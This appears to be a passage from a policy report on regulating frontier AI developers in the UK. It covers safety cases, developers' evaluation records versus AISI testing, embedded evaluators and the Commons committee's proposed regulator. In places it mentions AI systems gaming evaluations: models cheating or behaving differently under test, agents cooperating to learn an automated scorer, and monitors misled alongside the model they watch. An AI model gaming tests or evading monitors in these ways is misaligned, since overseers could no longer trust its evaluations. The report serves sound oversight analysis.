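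Much would depend on who reviews the safety case and whether they can reject it. If the developer approved its own safety cases, it could end up with one like the Nimrod's. An outside regulator would have to work quickly, since each day of delay would leave expensive chips idle or doing something else. Dallas accepts that a company's deadlines may affect which case an inspector reads first, but not how thoroughly the inspector reads it. An AI regulator could follow that rule only if it had enough staff to start reading before the pause, while the developer was still writing the case.

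Nuclear companies review their safety cases at least every ten years, and offshore operators every five. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that these reviews aim to give confidence that the case remains fundamentally sound. AI models change too quickly for a fixed interval of years, so reviews should instead follow events such as further training, new tools, wider access or a serious incident.

### What an AI regulator would lack

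**Agreed failure models.** Nuclear engineers systematically identify the faults that could occur in a plant and the consequences of each. Offshore engineers draw diagrams that connect each cause of a major accident to the barriers meant to stop it. No comparable list of failures exists for AI agents. Before the summer of 2026, a developer might reasonably have listed an agent escaping from its test environment, but probably not 700 agents cooperating to learn how an automated scorer worked. Barriers can also fail together. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, whatever misleads one may mislead the other.

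Companies in established industries know roughly how often a pump or valve fails because they have run thousands of them for decades. Serious incidents involving AI agents are too recent to give such figures. The figures would also become outdated quickly, because one model's failure rate may be a poor guide to its successor's. Developers' own counts of minor misbehaviour would be more useful if they all used the same definitions.

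Inspectors in established industries can compare a company's work with good practice that regulators have already judged adequate. For AI, they would find disagreement about how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities and how to score a model that cheats. Unlike a steel pipe, a frontier model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Agreed methods would help, but companies can abuse even a well-established test, as Grenfell showed.

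Given these gaps, a regulator could follow ONR's draft principles, which say inspectors may concentrate on the hazard when it is high or when they are uncertain about the risk. For a frontier model, the regulator would first ask how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed, and give little weight to the developer's estimate of how likely that is. It would then ask for safeguards that don't depend on that estimate, such as isolated computers, limits on what agents can reach, and people who can shut the agents down.

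## Should developers' records replace independent testing or guide it?

A UK regulator with a right to developers' records would still need someone to test the models, because a developer's files contain nothing about dangers it never looked for. The records would be more useful for deciding where AISI should spend its limited time. Evaluators who work inside a developer could read the files and run tests, but so far developers have decided how much these evaluators can see and publish.

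### Four arrangements

A regulator could use records and tests in four ways. With records alone, the regulator demands the developer's files, checks them against the computer logs and runs no tests. With tests alone, AISI tests each model without seeing the files. With records first, the regulator reads the files and then asks AISI to test whatever is missing or doubtful. With embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access comparable to its own staff. The ratings in the table are judgements because nobody has run all four side by side.

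| | Records alone | Tests alone | Records first | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of false reassurance | High, because the developer chose the tests | Fairly high, because a short test can give a low score | Lower, if testers also check claims that look sound | Lower, if evaluators choose what to examine |
| Speed | Days, if the records exist | Weeks for each model | Two or three weeks | Fast once evaluators are in place, but agreeing terms can take months |
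| Cost and staff | A few analysts | Many testers and a lot of computing | Analysts and a smaller team of testers | Several specialists at each developer |
| Reliance on cooperation | Low for existing files, if the law compels disclosure | High without a legal right to the model | Moderate, because the files still count if the developer refuses access | High without a legal right of entry |
| Security risk | Sensitive files may leave the developer | Outsiders use an unreleased model | Only selected files need to move | Files stay put, but evaluators see many secrets |

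Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged the main weakness of relying on developers' records. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An information notice would let a regulator see results left out of the published reports, but the developer would still have chosen which tests to run.

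Developers may also write one document for the regulator and use another internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. A legal filing and an internal policy have different purposes, so having both is not evidence of deceit, but a regulator should ask for the papers that executives used to make decisions.

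Independent testing alone would take more skilled people than the UK is likely to have. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Without developers' records, outside testers would spend much of their time rediscovering what the developers already know.

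The UK has experienced testers at AISI but no general right to developers' records. The European Commission can already demand those records. According to etailment, it is also building its own test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### From notice to targeted test

Suppose the imaginary model's developer plans to release it in 30 days and already has a legal duty to keep an index of every evaluation. On day 1, the regulator sends an information notice for the index, the risk assessment and the access logs, and gives the developer five days to reply.

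The file arrives on day 6. According to the risk assessment, the model's best score was 21 out of 40 hacking exercises, below the developer's threshold of 24. The index lists six full runs of the test, but by day 8 the regulator has matched it against the access logs and found eight runs.

On day 10 the developer explains that staff discarded the other two runs because a tool had broken. The regulator asks for the transcripts and configuration files from both runs. In one run the tool failed after three exercises, so staff were right to discard it. In the other the tool failed in only two exercises, and the model solved 25 of the remaining 38. That run also had five times the computing budget of the other runs.

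The files can't show whether the model was lucky that time or whether a bigger budget reliably makes it more dangerous, so the regulator asks AISI to test this. From day 13, AISI runs the 40 exercises three times on the same version of the model with the larger budget, and adds 20 new exercises that it wrote after the model's training ended. The model scores 26, 27 and 29 on the original exercises, all above 24, and 13 out of 20 on the new ones, whose answers it can't have memorised.

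On day 19 the regulator tells the developer that its model has crossed the threshold. The developer has 11 days to add safeguards or postpone the release.

Without the records, AISI might well have given the model the ordinary budget, scored it at about 20 and agreed with the developer. The outside test would then have made a misleading result look more reliable. If AISI had not run its own test, the developer could have argued for weeks that the run that scored 25 was a fluke. If the model had instead scored 18, 20 and 21 in AISI's runs with the larger budget, the developer would probably have been right, and the regulator should have let the release go ahead.

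AISI's test cannot show why the developer left the run out of its index. The file would be the same whether an engineer was careless or the developer was hiding the run, so the regulator would have to question staff.

The regulator can also use the index to find missing tests. If it lists no test in which several copies of the model work together, the regulator should ask for one, because the Hugging Face agents achieved more as a group than any could have alone. AISI could run that test in the days it has left before the release.

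### Testing claims that look sound

A regulator that tests only doubtful claims gives developers a reason to make every claim look sound. Suppose a safety case contains 20 claims, one of them false, and AISI has time to test five thoroughly enough to expose a false one. Suppose the regulator can use an honest file to list five doubtful claims, and the list includes the false one 60% of the time. A developer that doctors its file can keep the false claim off the list altogether. The table shows AISI's chance of finding the false claim.

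| How AISI chooses five claims | Honest file | Doctored file |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 20 | 25% | 25% |
| All five doubtful claims | 60% | 0% |
| Three doubtful claims and two at random from the other 15 | 41% | 13% |

The 41% comes from adding the two ways of finding the false claim:

0.6 × 3/5 + 0.4 × 2/15 ≈ 0.41

The two random tests reduce the chance of success when the developer's file is honest. The regulator should accept this drawback because a developer could then never be sure that a file with no apparent problems would keep testers away.

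### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded assessment removes most of the delay between a question and an answer. An evaluator who sees a discarded run can ask the engineer about it the same day. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer that refuses a request should explain why. They want evaluators to start with three areas:

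- how the developer monitors its internal agents
- what those agents have permission to do, and whether they can get round the limits
- whether models behave as intended throughout training and use

They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information before publication, but not findings it disliked. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board and then, if the developer did not deal with them, to a government body.

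Working on site can be safer than sending files elsewhere, because the developer can supervise evaluators and limit what they take away. But it also exposes evaluators to secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they join a competitor. A waiting period could put off some of the few people qualified to do the job.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise soon afterwards. In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. According to IBTimes UK, these include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care,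 even if they comply with AI legislation.

Progress since the pledges has been uneven. Mowshowitz argues that developers are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. A disclosure law could help by protecting employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions.

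The most detailed recent example of deep access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data the company supplied between mid-August and late October. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

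Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also said this review was separate from Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, so it does not show whether the company is keeping that pledge.

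McCandlish's concern about rivals is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator bound by secrecy. If METR's full report went to a UK regulator and a redacted version to everyone else, an official could check whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion. At present, the public has to trust METR's account of what the redactions removed and how much that material matters.

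### Who appoints and pays the evaluators?

Evaluators who want to keep working with a developer have a reason to be lenient with it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, has heard similar concerns from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying so that companies will let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that she wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

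A shared fund would not remove all the pressure on evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, yet one of its staff has described the pressure. It still depends on developers for access to their models and staff, and for free computing. An evaluator needs both secure income and secure access to be independent, and only someone other than the developer can guarantee both.

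On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers itself. Random Lengths News reports that the state would also set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. These are proposals for new legislation, so nobody yet knows whether assigning auditors this way works for AI.

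Developers have proposed a version of the same idea. In June Anthropic proposed that each large developer should hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and that a rating and assignment system should prevent "evaluator shopping" (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill under which the Department of Commerce would license evaluators and each of the largest developers would have to retain one. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, a critic of the bill, thinks third-party audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

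If a UK regulator wrote the questions, appointed the evaluator and charged developers a levy to cover the cost, the evaluator would not need to please the company it was testing. Skilled person reviews already work much like this when a financial regulator appoints the expert. It might instead exaggerate risks to please the regulator, so developers should have a right to reply to the evaluator's findings.

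A legal requirement can also make evaluation worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, but Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Much probably depends on what happens after a bad result. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, also of the Center, says evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty on companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

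### The Commons committee's recommendations

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689) on 18 November. Developers had told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Society for Computers and Law reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI.

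The proposed regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers, answerable to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

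The committee identified ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, including the lack of powers to access models and of independent verification. The list does not include the lack of a power to demand internal records. But developers could hardly substantiate their claims without handing over test results, and a verifier would need the underlying records to check those claims. The committee's plan therefore comes closest to a records-first approach, with the important addition of a power to stop a release.

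There is a good case for keeping the regulator separate from AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the committee's chair that "trusted relationships" allow it to test models. Companies may be less open with a body that could fine them. The campaign group ControlAI proposed in 2025 that the UK should instead build an independent regulator on AISI, which would avoid splitting a small group of experts between two organisations. If the two stayed separate, the regulator would need enough technical staff to question a developer's file and understand AISI's results, but it could leave most of the testing to AISI.

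The separation also creates a practical problem, because developers may stop treating AISI as a trusted partner if it gives its test results to a regulator that then blocks a release. The law could deal with this by requiring developers to give AISI access when the regulator requests a test, while leaving AISI's other work with companies voluntary and confidential.

Ministers had taken a different approach before the committee reported. In April, Kanishka Narayan was asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it is much less useful for a model that can attack another company's computers while its developer is still testing it.

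### Cost, leaks and lost investment

Some critics worry about having too few qualified evaluators. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, compares the risk to bridge inspections where only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. New companies could run out of money while they waited. The bill limits this danger by requiring continuous assessment only from developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. A $1 million audit would take less than 0.02% of such a company's revenue. A UK law could set a similar threshold, though it might then miss a small company with a dangerous model.

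The shortage would still matter for the largest developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework because policymakers have yet to build most of the measurement methods and evaluation bodies it depends on.

Starting with developers' records reduces the demand for scarce testers but adds work for the developer, which has to answer the notice and the follow-up questions. The extra work would be modest if the developer already keeps an index for its own use, and larger if every country asks for the same information in a different form. The UK could accept documents written for the European Union as part of a reply.

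The danger of leaks is greatest when a regulator keeps several companies' files in one place. Transcripts of successful attacks could help criminals, and training details could help competitors. British government systems may not be a safe place to store them. The government recently used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems and then fixed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyber attack that ministers are treating as AI-enabled.

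A regulator can avoid collecting most of this material. In the example of the imaginary model, it needed the index, the risk assessment and the access logs, but the transcripts of only two runs. Its staff could have read those on the developer's premises or through a connection that did not allow copying. This would be slower, and cost more if the developer worked only in California, but much less could be stolen from the regulator.

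Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks supports practical safeguards but warns against heavy-handed regulation that would damage British competitiveness. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous model testing could slow releases. A developer could respond to a slow UK process by releasing its model elsewhere first. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the file while the developer was still testing. In the example, the check was finished within 30 days only because the developer already had an index and answered each question within days.

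### When the US blocked AISI's access

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to some of the models it most wanted to test. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told the committee's chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

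Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

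Just a request from the US government was enough, because AISI had no legal right to the models. The UK also could not substitute American test results, because in June White House officials had told AISI's US counterpart to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order.

Anthropic's records on Mythos 5.1 could have partly filled the gap by showing a regulator which dangerous abilities the company had found and which safeguards it was relying on. But a government that objects to sharing a model before release would probably also object to sharing detailed evidence of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic has most of its staff and assets in the United States, so it might well have followed the White House's request over a UK notice.

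The regulator would have had a better chance of obtaining less sensitive records, such as scores, a list of tests and the decision paper without technical details. Documents already filed in Brussels would be even easier to obtain. There may be none for Mythos 5.1, however, because Anthropic made it available only to American organisations and may not have had to write a Model Report for the EU.

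A notice sent on 1 September would also have been slow. The interruption lasted about six weeks, but Ofcom waited about eight months for data when Meta, X and TikTok went to court. Records would therefore work as a fallback only if developers had to file a basic set at fixed points during training, before any dispute began. Condition 14 of a nuclear site licence already works similarly.

If the regulator has a developer's records but AISI has no access to the model, the regulator should not treat the developer's low scores as if AISI had confirmed them. It could assume that the new model is at least as dangerous as the last one AISI tested, and require matching safeguards for any use in the UK until testers get access. A developer that wanted to sell a safer model in Britain would then have a commercial reason to press its own government to let AISI test it.
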